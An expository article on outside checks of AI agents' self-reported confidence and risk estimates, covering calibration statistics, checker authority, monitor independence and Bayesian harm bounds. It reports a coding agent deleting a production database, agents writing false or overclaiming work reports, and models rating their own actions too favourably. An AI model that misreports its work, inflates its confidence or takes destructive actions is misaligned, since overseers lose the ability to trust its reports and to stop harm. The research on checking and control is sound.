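# Outside checks on AI systems' own estimates, and whether the checker may intervene

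## What an AI system reports about itself, and what an outside check is

AI systems built on language models report estimates about their own work, such as how likely an answer is to be right, how much damage a command could do, or whether a job is finished. People and other programs act on these estimates, often without seeing the process that produced them. An outside check is a test of such an estimate by another party, the checker, which may be a program, a second model, a person or an organisation. Research on outside checks covers how a checker can find out whether an estimate is right and how much power the checker should have over the system.

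Suppose an online shop uses a software agent, a language model that can run commands on the shop's computers. An engineer asks the agent to delete a seemingly unused column from the table of customer orders. The agent replies that it is 97% sure the change is safe, and it rates the risk "low". The engineer could let the change run and see whether the shop still works. She could repeat the request to the same model and see whether it gives 97% again, or have a colleague judge the change without seeing the agent's figure. She could also hold the change until she has an answer.

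In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, an American software company, in nine seconds, according to the company's founder, Jeremy Crane. ACS, the Australian computing society, reported his account. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written summary in an incident database, reports a resulting outage of 30 hours.

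### Four kinds of report

The 97% is the agent's confidence in its answer. It means that, over many cases, about 97 in 100 of the changes the agent calls safe with 97% confidence should turn out safe.

"Low" is an estimate of harm, and its meaning is looser because harm depends on severity as well as likelihood. A 3% chance of failure matters much more on the only copy of the orders than on a test copy. OpenHands, an open-source framework for building coding agents, uses a closely similar rating, which the model must write into its own tool calls (the commands it sends to other software). OpenHands describes LOW as safe operations with minimal security impact and HIGH as significant impact that requires confirmation, with MEDIUM between them and UNKNOWN for cases where no level could be found. These descriptions don't include frequencies, so a checker must first decide what would count as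 a wrong "low". *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) provides one possible rubric, in which an outside judge scores an agent's tool calls from 3, for almost no chance of a risky outcome, down to 0, for a likely and severe one. A likely mild outcome and a possible severe outcome both score 1, and no record of outcomes could show whether they should be scored equally.

Once the change has run, the agent may add that the column is gone and that all tests pass. These are claims about finished work, and records can often be used to check them. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case similar to the invented one. A user asked an agent to repair a database that was missing tables. The agent edited the code and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got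 the same errors, because the new routine discarded every block of database commands that began with a comment, and all of them did. Of 435 work reports the researchers sampled, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that was false or went further than the records supported. Making such a claim is different from failing at the task, since an agent can fail and describe the failure accurately.

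The engineer might also ask why the agent rated the risk "low", and the agent might answer that it had weighed the state of the backups and found no conflict. This answer describes an internal state, but accuracy alone would not make it introspection, since a model could produce a plausible account by guessing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore also requires that the report depend causally on the state it describes, and that this dependence run inside the model rather than through the model's reading of its own earlier output. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adds that the report must come from a representation of the state, not from a direct translation of the state into words. A reader who has only the agent's answer can test very little of this.

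### Why the process behind a report is hard to inspect

The figure of 97% looks like an instrument reading, but the model produces it in the same way as any other text. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software picks a token. *ConfTuner* (2025), which presents a method for training models to state their confidence, writes this out for a scale from 0 to 100. If *f*ᵢ is the score of the token for confidence level *i*, the model's probability of printing that level is

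*q*ᵢ = exp(*f*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ), with *j* running over all the levels.

The agent may have given "95" almost the same probability as "97", but the engineer sees only the number it output. Models also tend to reuse a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on three datasets and found that the three most common values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of all stated confidences on the usual 0–100 scale. Two answers given the same 95% confidence may therefore differ considerably.

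One remedy is to ignore the stated number and use the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its own answer. The two quantities can differ widely, and the token probability also depends on the text that comes before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held the answers and the stated confidences fixed for five open models on four question sets, and changed only the preceding text. The average token score of the same answers was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 inside the prompt that had asked for a guess and a probability. A checker who uses token probabilities therefore has to specify the context in which they were measured.

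The checker also needs access. With black-box access, a checker sees only what goes into a system and what comes out. With white-box access, it also sees the weights, which are the numbers set by training, and the activations, which are the intermediate values computed as the model processes a text. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) note in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that most deployed models do not expose even their token probabilities. They used white-box access to study Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and found a signal for confidence in the activations just after the model's answer, before it printed its confidence rating. When they replaced those activations with ones from a low-confidence question, the stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same. Six measures of token probability together explained only 10% of the variation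 in stated confidence, while the activations at that position explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model really evaluates its answer.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, report less reassuring results for three smaller open models. They used the models' activations to fit one linear predictor of how often the model was right and another of its stated confidence. The two predictors had almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction. Both studies' results can be true, because a model's stated confidence may come from a genuine internal evaluation that tracks accuracy badly. Neither study covers the largest commercial models, and an engineer with black-box access to her agent could not repeat either study on it.

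### Three ways of checking

Outcome checking compares an estimate with the correct answer or actual outcome, called the label. For the 97% estimate, someone must first define the label, for instance that no order fails to load in the week after the change. For finished work, the logs may already contain the label. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files and then searched the record of each run. They counted a file as touched if the agent's tool output contained at least one line found in no other file. They could tell that an agent had misreported its work, without guessing its intentions, if it claimed a full review but some file failed even this lenient test.

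Replay means running the declared computation again and comparing the result with the declared result. If a supplier claims that a particular model produced the 97% from a particular prompt, replay can reveal that the supplier used a cheaper model or altered the figure. Replay does not check the database itself, so if the model is wrong about the change, an exact rerun will repeat the error and the replay will succeed.

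In re-estimation, a separate party estimates the same quantity by its own means, and the checker compares the two estimates. The colleague might search the shop's code for programs that still read the column and arrive at 60%. The gap between 60% and 97% shows that at least one estimate is off, but not which one. If both parties make the same mistake for a common reason, such as similar training data, they have a shared error, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. People often call both replay and re-estimation "recomputation", but replay tests where a number came from, while re-estimation tests whether it is plausible.

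Before the change runs, the engineer can use only replay and re-estimation. Outcome checking uses the actual results, which are available too late for this change.

### Scoring confidence against outcomes

A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same definition. Suppose the shop has kept 200 of the agent's past answers, given at three levels of confidence.

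| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Share of answers | Gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 78 | 78% | 12 | 0.50 | 6.0 |
| 70% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 5 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| All | 200 | 145 | 72.5% | | 1.00 | 8.5 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, weighted by how often the system uses each confidence level. Here it is 8.5 points, or 0.085. The agent is overconfident at 90% and slightly underconfident at the lower levels. ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so these errors do not cancel. If a system states many different confidence values, the checker groups them into bins. Kim and Kang use ten bins of equal width by default.

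A low ECE does not make a report useful. An agent that attached 72.5% to each of these answers would have an ECE of zero but would not help the engineer find the wrong ones. Researchers therefore often add AUROC, the probability that a right answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one. It is 0.5 when confidence carries no information and 1 when the ranking is perfect.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a system gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it really holds. The agent in the table scores 0.200 and a constant 72.5% scores 0.199, so by this measure the agent's varying confidence was no more useful to the shop than a single fixed number.

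The engineer can't use any of these scores to judge the 97% estimate on its own. Even if the change destroys the orders, the agent could be perfectly calibrated, because about three in every hundred such changes would still go wrong. The engineer needs a history of comparable reports, and statistics limits what even a long history can establish.

### What a checker may do with its finding

A checker's authority over the system can stop at any of five levels:

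- Report: the checker records its finding, and someone may read it later. The shop learns at the end of the month that the agent's "low" ratings were often wrong.
- Warn: the checker alerts a person or another program at the time. The change goes ahead unless the recipient acts.
- Gate: the checker holds the change until someone approves it.
- Halt: the checker stops the running agent, along with whatever else the agent was doing.
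- Override: the checker replaces the agent's action with another, for instance by making the change on a copy of the table.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, similarly separate oversight from control. Borrowing from the study of company boards, they define control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". They describe oversight as observation, often after the fact, that serves to detect and repair problems, but add that oversight meant to prevent harm ultimately requires control. For example, a warning protects a database only if the recipient can stop the change in time, and people can't reliably read an alert and act on it within the nine seconds that the PocketOS deletion took.

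*The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) describes an analyser that rates the risk of each tool call and a separate policy that decides whether the call needs the user's approval. If it does, the agent pauses until the user approves or rejects the call. By default, according to OpenHands, only ratings of HIGH or UNKNOWN trigger the pause. If the model's own rating were the only input, the shop's change would be rated LOW and run at once without approval, even with the policy working as designed.

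The checker's own mistakes do more harm when it has more authority, because a mistaken override changes the database, whereas a mistaken report wastes a reader's time. Gates also prevent some estimates from being tested. If the engineer blocks the change, nobody finds out whether it was safe, so the shop can't score the 97% estimate against the outcome.

### Independence

A program counts as independent when its verdict rests on something other than the system's report. The OpenHands analyser that supplies the model's risk rating is separate code, but it isn't independent because it only passes on the value the model wrote. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes newer analysers in the same framework that check the command itself against fixed rules, one of them for catastrophic deletions. OpenHands can combine several analysers and use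 the most severe verdict, treating any analyser that fails as a verdict of HIGH. A rule that matched the shop's command could then override the agent's "low" rating. However, fixed rules catch only what their writers foresaw, and deleting one column may look like routine maintenance.

How independently a model rates an action depends partly on how the action is presented to it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the risk or correctness of actions. The models often rated the same action more favourably when it appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation than when a user presented it in a new conversation. Merely telling a model that it had written the action had little effect. In a test on code patches, AUROC fell from 0.99 in a new conversation to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. The shop should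 therefore at least ask its question about the database in a new conversation. Using a model from another developer adds some independence, though the two models can still share errors.

Between organisations, the difficulties are conflicting interests and limited access. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, says that a company assessing its own system benefits from access to the relevant material, and that internal evaluation was then the more mature practice. It also warns that companies may be more forgiving of themselves than outsiders would be, and cites a comment that letting developers certify their own software is "a clear conflict of interest". It says an audit should cover, among other things, whether the system is reviewed internally by someone who has enough power and no direct part in building or running it. An outside auditor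 has fewer reasons to be lenient but may see only what the company chooses to show. Embedded evaluators, who are outside staff working inside an AI company with access to internal material, are meant to reduce this problem.

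## Mathematical limits on checking estimates against outcomes

To compare a system's stated confidence with outcomes, a checker needs the confidence to reflect what the system expects, and it needs enough outcomes. Scoring rules can give the system a reason to report its real belief. When errors are rare, the checker can need tens of thousands of outcomes.

### Why a proper scoring rule rewards the real belief

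Suppose the shop's agent believes that a change has a 70% chance of being safe. The shop scores its report *r* with the Brier score, so the penalty is (1 − *r*)² if the change proves safe and *r*² if it doesn't. The agent's expected penalty is

0.7(1 − *r*)² + 0.3*r*² = (*r* − 0.7)² + 0.21

The 0.21 comes from uncertainty about the change, and no report can remove it. The agent controls only the squared term, which is zero when it reports 0.7. A report of 0.9 raises the expected penalty to 0.25. The same algebra holds for any belief, which makes the rule proper.

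Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the shop set the penalty equal to the distance between report and outcome, the honest report of 0.7 would have an average penalty of 0.42, while a report of 1 would average only 0.30. An agent that minimised this penalty would report 1 for any change it thought was more likely safe than not.

Even a proper scoring rule works only if the report doesn't affect the agent's other rewards. In the shop, a high figure also gets the change approved. If training rewarded finished jobs as well as accurate figures, the agent could gain more from reporting 97% than it lost on the Brier score.

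### Scoring only the reports that nobody reads

One theoretical scheme removes this second incentive by scoring a report only when nobody sees it. An isolated system has a single output channel, through which it sends *q*, its estimate of some quantity *u*. Both are numbers between 0 and 1. Here *u* could be 1 if the change is safe and 0 if it isn't. Occasionally a random process erases the message before anyone reads it. The system earns 2*qu* − *q*² when that happens and nothing otherwise.

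Write *Q* for the system's own expectation of *u*, and P(E) for the probability of erasure. The expected score is

P(E) × (2*qQ* − *q*²)

The derivative of the bracket with respect to *q* is 2*Q* − 2*q*, which is zero at *q* = *Q*. The second derivative is −2, so this point is a maximum. With *Q* = 0.7, the bracket equals 0.49 for a report of 0.7 and 0.45 for a report of 0.9. Most messages survive, and people then read a number that the system chose as if nobody would read it. The system gains nothing by using the number to influence them.

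The scheme works only if erasure is independent of both *u* and *q*, nobody can reconstruct an erased message, and the system has no other way to influence *u*. The last condition rules out an agent that itself makes the database change. A system that reports *q* = *Q* expects to earn P(E) × *Q*², so it can earn more by pushing *u* up. That might be harmless if *u* measures safety, but if *u* measured damage, the agent would gain by causing it. Changing the score to −(*u* − *q*)² leaves the best report at *Q* but rewards the agent for making the outcome more predictable, even if it is predictably bad.

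A further objection is that the scheme amounts to ordinary supervised learning in which people hide the system's outputs while they gather training data. It therefore reveals the expectations of a system trained on this objective, but not the beliefs of an agent trained for another task, such as finishing coding jobs, which is the case that matters to the shop. The incentive may also be weak in practice. If erasure happens 1% of the time, reporting 0.9 instead of 0.7 loses only 0.0004 points on average. An ideal maximiser would still avoid that loss, but a loss that small might have little effect on training.

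Someone must also observe *u* in the erased cases to compute the score, so the checker still needs labels even when it elicits an honest number.

### How precisely a record can measure calibration

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, a single-author preprint from April 2026, derives limits on how well a checker can estimate ECE from a limited number of labels. The results use five symbols:

- *m* is the number of labelled answers.
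- ε is the system's error rate.
- Δ(*p*) is the calibration gap at confidence *p*, meaning the accuracy at that confidence minus *p*.
- *L* limits how fast the gap can change. With *L* = 1, moving from 90% to 91% confidence changes the gap by at most one point.
- δ is the size of miscalibration that the checker wants to find, or the precision it wants.

The checker needs *L* because it has to group finely graded confidences into bins. Wide bins can hide miscalibration, because overconfidence at one end cancels underconfidence at the other. With *B* equal bins, this error is at most about *L*/*B*. Narrow bins hold few answers each, so chance affects them more, and the resulting error is about √(ε*B*/*m*). This second error shrinks as the error rate ε falls, because the outcomes of a system that is nearly always right vary little.

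The two errors balance at *B* = (*L*²*m*/ε)^(1/3), which gives a total error of about

(*L*ε/*m*)^(1/3)

Wang calls this the passive rate, because the checker takes test cases as they come. A precision of δ requires *m* = *L*ε/δ³ labels, so halving the error takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times as many for a simple average.

Detection is easier because the checker only has to distinguish a calibrated system from one whose accuracy falls short of its confidence by the same δ everywhere. This takes about ε/δ² labels. The table sets *L* = 1 and omits constant factors.

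| Error rate | Labels to detect a gap as large as the error rate | Labels to estimate ECE to within the error rate | Labels to estimate ECE to within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 400 | 50,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 40,000 | 5,000 |

The missing constants matter. In the first row, a calibrated system would average one error in 20 answers and a system with a 5-point gap would average two, which is too small a difference to detect reliably. A conventional test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and catches the gap 80% of the time needs roughly 150 labels. The point where *m* × ε is about 1 is better read as the scale at which detection starts to become possible than as the "sharp phase transition" Wang describes.

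Wang's summary, "better models are harder to audit", applies to the two middle columns, where the required precision tightens as errors become rarer. Tightening it makes sense if the shop cares whether changes fail twice as often as the agent estimates. If the required precision is fixed at one point, as in the last column, auditing a better model takes fewer labels.

### Applying the rate to real benchmarks

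Wang treats (*L*ε/*m*)^(1/3) as a floor below which a reported difference in calibration is noise. For MMLU, a benchmark of *m* = 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the preprint's text gives a floor of 0.028 at an error rate of ε = 0.16 and *L* = 1.4. The formula gives 0.025, as does a table in the appendix. With that correction, calibration on MMLU is about 4.1 times harder to verify than accuracy, rather than 4.7 times as claimed.

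A larger problem is that the formula describes how the error grows and shrinks in the worst case, not a measured noise level. The factor in front of it may be well above or below 1. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives a bound that includes the constants. For a test as large as MMLU, with accuracy changing no faster than confidence and the best number of bins (about 55), this bound guarantees an average error of at most 0.11. The actual error may be much smaller, but a checker could not quote 0.025 as a guarantee or use it as a strict cut-off.

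Wang also applies the calibration floor to differences in accuracy. On the 1,534 MMLU questions about professional law, the best of three models scored 0.72 and the others 0.68. Wang treats this gap as noise because the calibration floor is 0.175, but the preprint's own formula for accuracy gives a floor of about 0.023, which the gap exceeds. The claim that 65% of MMLU's subject rankings are noise depends on the same comparison, so it is little evidence of which model is more accurate.

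### What earlier work had already established

The cube-root rate is better supported than these applications. Wang presents the preprint as completing two earlier papers, one of them *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* by Sun, Song and Hero (2023). Wang cites that paper under a wrong title, gives wrong first names for two of its authors, and describes its result as a bound on estimating ECE. Sun and colleagues actually studied recalibration, which replaces each stated confidence with a corrected one learned from labels. They showed that the squared error of the corrected confidences falls as *m*^(−2/3) when the number of bins grows as *m*^(1/3). The square root of that error has the same cube-root order, but the task is recalibration rather than estimating ECE.

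Futami and Fujisawa found that the error in estimating ECE shrinks as *m*^(−1/3) with the best number of bins. They also showed that binning pushes the measured ECE below the true value on average, while chance variation within bins pushes it up, so the measurement may be too low or too high. They argued that no method could beat the cube-root rate, by comparison with a textbook result on estimating whole curves, although Wang says they left the question open. The comparison isn't a complete proof, since estimating the average size of a gap may be easier than estimating the whole curve.

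Wang adds a direct lower bound and an analysis of the error rate's role. The lower bound falls short of the upper bound by a logarithmic factor, which the preprint acknowledges. One of the preprint's alternative proofs fails because it compares only gap curves with the same ECE, which can't show that ECE is hard to estimate. The main argument instead adapts a 1999 result on estimating the average size of an unknown function. The preprint has apparently drawn no published reply.

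A checker can find a uniform gap by counting errors, because the gap changes their total. But if the agent is overconfident at 91%, underconfident at 92%, overconfident at 93%, and so on, the total may look right. In *T-Cal*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2022) show that for yes-or-no outcomes and a gap that changes at a limited rate, the number of labels needed to detect a gap of size δ must grow as δ^(−2.5). For a uniform gap, it grows as δ^(−2). If the gap is continuous but can change arbitrarily fast, no number of labels guarantees detection.

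The T-Cal test tries several bin widths, and in each bin it subtracts the squared gap that chance alone would produce. On CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, ranking classifiers by their measured expected calibration error (ECE) could give a different picture from the test results. T-Cal found significant miscalibration in one classifier with an ECE of 0.62% after recalibration, but no significant evidence against perfect calibration in another with an ECE of 1.13%.

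Language models that state their confidence in words may be easier to check than the theory suggests. The lower bound for the passive rate assumes that confidence spreads smoothly over a range, but in *Beyond 0–100*, three values made up most of the stated confidences on the usual scale. If a system uses only *k* values, the checker can measure accuracy at each one separately, without bins or any assumption about *L*. The error is about √(*k*ε/*m*). With three values and 5% errors, the checker needs about 60 labels instead of 400 for a precision of 5 points, leaving out constants.

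### Letting the checker choose its test cases

A checker can often see the system's confidence without obtaining labels, so it could choose the confidence levels at which to collect them. Wang claims that this active approach reduces the error to about √(ε/*m*), whatever the value of *L*. At an error rate of 5%, estimation would then need about 20 labels instead of 400, roughly as many as detection.

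The proposed method first samples evenly spaced confidence levels to find where the system is overconfident and where it is underconfident. It then uses the remaining labels at levels where the direction of the error is clear. There, the checker can average the signed gaps between confidence and outcomes, so chance errors tend to cancel instead of adding up as they would in an average of absolute gaps.

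The proof that this method reaches the stated rate contains a mistake. It relies on the levels with an unclear direction forming a narrow zone, which doesn't follow from the limit on how fast the gap can change. The gap might not change at all, so a nearly calibrated system could have a tiny gap across the whole range. The rate may still be achievable, but this proof doesn't establish it. The other half of the result, that no active method can beat √(ε/*m*), doesn't depend on this step.

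Wang also tested the idea on stored MMLU answers from three models. With 2,000 queries, the active method's errors stayed between 0.0077 and 0.0092 while estimates of *L* ranged from 1.41 to 2.45. This supports the claim for these models, whose confidence was above 0.99 on 77% to 92% of questions. The preprint puts the theoretical gain at about fivefold for 10,000 labels, an error rate of 0.16 and *L* = 2.5, but its formula, (*L*²*m*/ε)^(1/6), gives about 8.5.

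### Checking without labels

Labels are expensive, so checkers often ask a second model to judge the answers, or ask the same model several times and compare its answers. Wang proves that, without labels, any such method's estimate of expected calibration error (ECE) has a worst-case error of at least *L*/2 or 1/2, whichever is smaller, however many questions the checker uses.

The proof compares two worlds in which the model gives the same answers with the same confidences, but is calibrated in one and badly miscalibrated in the other. A label-free method gets the same data in both worlds, so it gives the same estimate, which must be far off in at least one. The second world is impossible as written in the preprint, because it adds as much as 100 points to a confidence already close to 100%, giving an accuracy of nearly 200%. Subtracting the points instead repairs the argument. For example,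 a model that always states 95% confidence could be right 95% of the time or never, so any single estimate of its ECE must be wrong by at least 47.5 points in one of the two cases.

A worst-case bound doesn't support Wang's conclusion that self-evaluation provides "exactly zero information about calibration", or its extension to model judges of any capability. If the question is 17 × 24, there is no second world in which 408 is wrong, so a judge that works out the product in effect produces its own label and can mark the answer. The colleague who searches the shop's code before judging the agent's change is in a similar position, because the code partly determines whether the change will break anything. The theorem does show that a label-free check depends on an assumption about how well the checker's knowledge matches the truth. The checker can't find out how good that assumption is without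 some labels.

The accompanying experiment adds little. Wang divided MMLU answers into confidence bins and tested whether confidence predicted the size of the calibration gap. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.53, and two of the three were not statistically significant. Because the correlations were moderate and the bins were few, the lack of significance is weak evidence that no relationship exists. The experiment also did not test model judges.

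### What access to the weights could change

Another of Wang's theorems, "White-Box Irrelevance", applies to a checker that knows the model's weights, architecture and training data and has *m* fresh labels. Even then, the worst-case error is at least a constant times √(ε/*m*). The reasoning is sound in outline, because calibration depends on the world as well as on the model. For example, the engineer can't learn from the agent's weights whether some forgotten program at the shop still reads the column.

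The title, however, overstates the theorem. With a 5% error rate and a 5-point gap, the bound rules out a check that uses far fewer than 20 labels, again up to constants, while passive estimation needs about 400. White-box access could therefore reduce the number of labels needed twentyfold without contradicting the theorem. Experiments on model internals would have to show whether it does so in practice.

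The preprint describes one way access could help. If the checker learns that the gap must follow a curve with a few adjustable parameters, its error shrinks as 1/√*m*. Temperature scaling, a common correction that uses a single setting to make all of a model's confidences more or less extreme, produces such a curve. Wang estimates that this makes checking about 20 times more data-efficient for 10,000 labels when *L*ε is 0.05, but by the stated formula, the error falls by a factor of only about 1.7.

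*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) also supports the idea that knowing the predictor doesn't replace labels. It studies multicalibration, which requires a system to be calibrated within many groups of cases as well as overall. It proves that the number of samples needed to estimate the multicalibration error grows at least as 1/δ², even if the checker has unlimited computing power and knows both the predictor and the distribution of inputs.

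### Long chains of steps and many groups

Wang argues that the number of labels needed to check an agent grows exponentially with the number of steps it takes. In this model, each step can amplify small differences in its input by a factor of up to *L*, so a chain of *K* steps can amplify them by up to *L*^*K*. The final calibration gap may therefore change very quickly with confidence, and the passive estimate then needs about *L*^*K* × ε/δ³ labels. For ten steps with *L* = 2, this is 1,024 times as many labels as for a single step with *L* = 1.

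However, the amplification factor is only an upper limit, so it can't prove that checking must be that demanding. The preprint notes that steps that dampen differences reduce the factor. In its one test with real models, Llama-3.1-405B passed its output to Qwen3-Next-80B. The estimated *L* rose from 1.41 for a single model to 3.05, but two stages are too few to establish exponential growth.

Wang also says that tools make end-to-end checking impossible with any number of samples, because a tool's output can jump when its input changes slightly. This would seriously limit checks on coding agents, which use tools constantly, but only if the checker has to pool similar confidence values. If the shop's agent ends each job with one of three confidence levels, the engineer can compare each level with the results of finished jobs. This comparison doesn't depend on how many steps each job took, although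 long jobs may take longer to label.

Checking estimates for each group separately takes more labels. In a random sample, a group that makes up 5% of cases receives 5% of the labels, so the checker needs 20 times as many labels overall to reach the same precision for that group. Wang uses this to argue that an audit under the EU's AI Act could be infeasible. The example assumes ten groups, the smallest making up 5% of cases, an error rate of 5% and a precision of 2 percentage points. Wang calculates that this would take 1.25 million labels, compared with about 707,000 available medical images. That total counts a separate random sample for each group, but all ten can share one. The same formula then gives 125,000 labels, plus some allowance for making ten comparisons at once, so the available images would be enough.

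### Measures that need fewer labels

Estimating ECE to within δ takes about 1/δ³ labels, but some other measures of calibration need fewer. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) introduces ATB, which uses the gaps between confidence and accuracy above and below a dividing line in the confidence scale, so a checker doesn't have to measure accuracy in many narrow bins. Estimating ATB to within δ takes about 1/δ² labels. For a precision of 5 percentage points, that is 400 labels, compared with 8,000 for ECE, ignoring constant factors. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) offers another measure with nearly the same rate as ATB, designed to limit how much a person loses by acting on the forecasts as stated.

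That paper also proves that its measure can't do better than 1/√*m*, using the example of a forecaster that gives 50% for every toss of a fair coin. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but 100 tosses will often produce 55 or 45 heads, and from that record alone the forecaster looks about 5 percentage points off. Any measure that reflects what a decision-maker could have gained on that record will include some of this chance error.

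Correcting a system's confidences can take more data than measuring how wrong they are. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) finds that producing a predictor calibrated across many groups takes about 1/δ³ samples. A business that only wants to know whether to trust its agent may therefore need much less data than one that wants to correct the agent's figures for every kind of job.

The Brier score is cheaper still to understand, because it is a plain average. It needs no bins and no assumption about *L*. With 400 labels, its standard error is at most 0.025 and usually smaller. It doesn't isolate calibration, but Sun and colleagues use a standard formula that splits it into three parts:

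Brier score = variance of the outcomes − sharpness + miscalibration

Sharpness measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, and miscalibration is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. For the shop's 200 answers, the variance is 0.199, the sharpness 0.008 and the miscalibration 0.008, which gives the score of 0.200. The agent's confidence separates better answers from worse ones, but miscalibration cancels the benefit. If the engineer replaced 90% with 78%, 70% with 75% and 50% with 55%, the score on these answers would fall to about 0.192. She would need new labels to confirm the improvement, because she chose the corrections to fit the old ones.

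All these sample sizes depend on the labelled cases resembling the cases the checker has to assess. If the shop moves from small edits to major database work, its old record may no longer apply. Sun and colleagues analyse a limited kind of change, in which the overall share of right answers shifts but the typical features of right and wrong answers stay the same. A checker can then adapt a correction learned from plentiful old labels. To bring the squared error down to 0.01, it needs on the order of 100 new labels, compared with 1,000 if it starts again. If the agent begins to make new kinds of mistakes, the assumption fails and the smaller number of labels is no longer guaranteed to be enough.

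## Mathematical models of a checker that can block or switch off

Even if the agent has a good record, the engineer has to approve or block each change before seeing its outcome. Some mathematical models of this decision are about when to block, which is hard if the checker doesn't know which account of the world is right. Others are about who should decide, and whether a system gains or loses by letting someone else control its off switch.

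### Blocking on the most cautious plausible theory

Suppose the shop runs a risk estimator separate from the agent. The estimator uses three theories about the column the agent plans to delete. Each theory has a weight, its probability given the evidence so far, and implies a probability that the deletion does harm.

| Theory | Weight | Harm probability | Weight × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program reads the column | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
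| Only a monthly sales report reads it | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| The checkout program reads it | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| All | 1.0 | | 0.062 |

The estimator calculates the weights using Bayes' rule. It multiplies each theory's starting weight by the probability of the observed data under that theory, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If all three theories started with a weight of one third, the shop's logs were six times as likely under "no program" as under "checkout".

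The weighted average of the harm probabilities is 0.062, so if the shop blocks any change with a risk above 0.1, this one goes ahead. But if the checkout program reads the column, the real risk is 0.5.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose that the checker use the highest harm probability given by any plausible theory. If the true theory is among the plausible ones, this probability is an upper limit on the real risk, even though the checker doesn't know which theory is true. The hard part is defining "plausible", and they analyse two rules for doing so.

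The product rule selects the theory whose weight times harm probability is largest, and uses that theory's harm probability as the bound. Here "checkout" has the largest product, so the bound is 0.5 and the shop blocks the change.

This bound is valid once the true theory has the largest weight. The chosen theory's weight is then no larger than the true theory's, but its product of weight and harm probability is at least as large, so its harm probability can't be smaller. Bengio and colleagues assume that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source, that the theories form a countable list without duplicates, and that the true theory starts with a weight above zero. Under these conditions, the true theory's weight tends to 1. The result doesn't give the number of observations needed for the true theory to have the largest weight, so the shop couldn't tell whether the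 bound was valid yet. The bound can also be much too high. If no program reads the column, the real risk is 0.01, a fiftieth of the bound.

The independence assumption fails for a working agent because each of its actions affects what it observes next. The shortlist rule doesn't need that assumption. It sorts the theories from heaviest to lightest and keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all heavier ones. The bound is the highest probability of harm given by any theory on the shortlist. In the shop's case, "checkout" stays on the list only if α is 0.1 or less. With α = 0.2, the list contains the other two theories, the bound is 0.02, and the change goes through.

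The choice of α therefore decides the case, and the guarantee restricts that choice. Let *w* be the starting weight of the true theory and η the probability of failure that the shop will accept. The condition is

α < η × *w*

If it holds, then with probability at least 1 − η the bound is valid for every action at every time. The argument has three steps:

1. Bad luck can make the evidence count against the true theory, but the inverse of its weight doesn't rise on average. Bengio and colleagues compare this quantity to the price of a share on which nobody can expect a profit. The chance that such a price ever grows by a factor of 1/η is at most η. So, with probability at least 1 − η, the true theory's weight never falls below η × *w*.
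2. All the weights add up to 1. A theory whose weight is above α is therefore always on the shortlist, and the condition keeps the true theory above α.
3. The highest harm probability on a list that includes the true theory can't be lower than the true one.

If three theories each start with a probability of one third and the shop accepts a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, α must be below about 0.017. "Checkout" then stays on the list, so the shop blocks the change. To drop "Checkout", the shop would need α above 0.1, and the guarantee would then hold with a probability of less than 70%.

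Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that doesn't use the shortlist and instead divides the largest product by η × *w*. In this example the bound is 0.050/0.017, or about 3, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

### What the guarantee assumes

Both rules fail if the true theory isn't on the list. In the shop example, all three theories might omit an outside accounting service that reads the column once a year. The estimator could then rate the deletion as safe under every theory it has.

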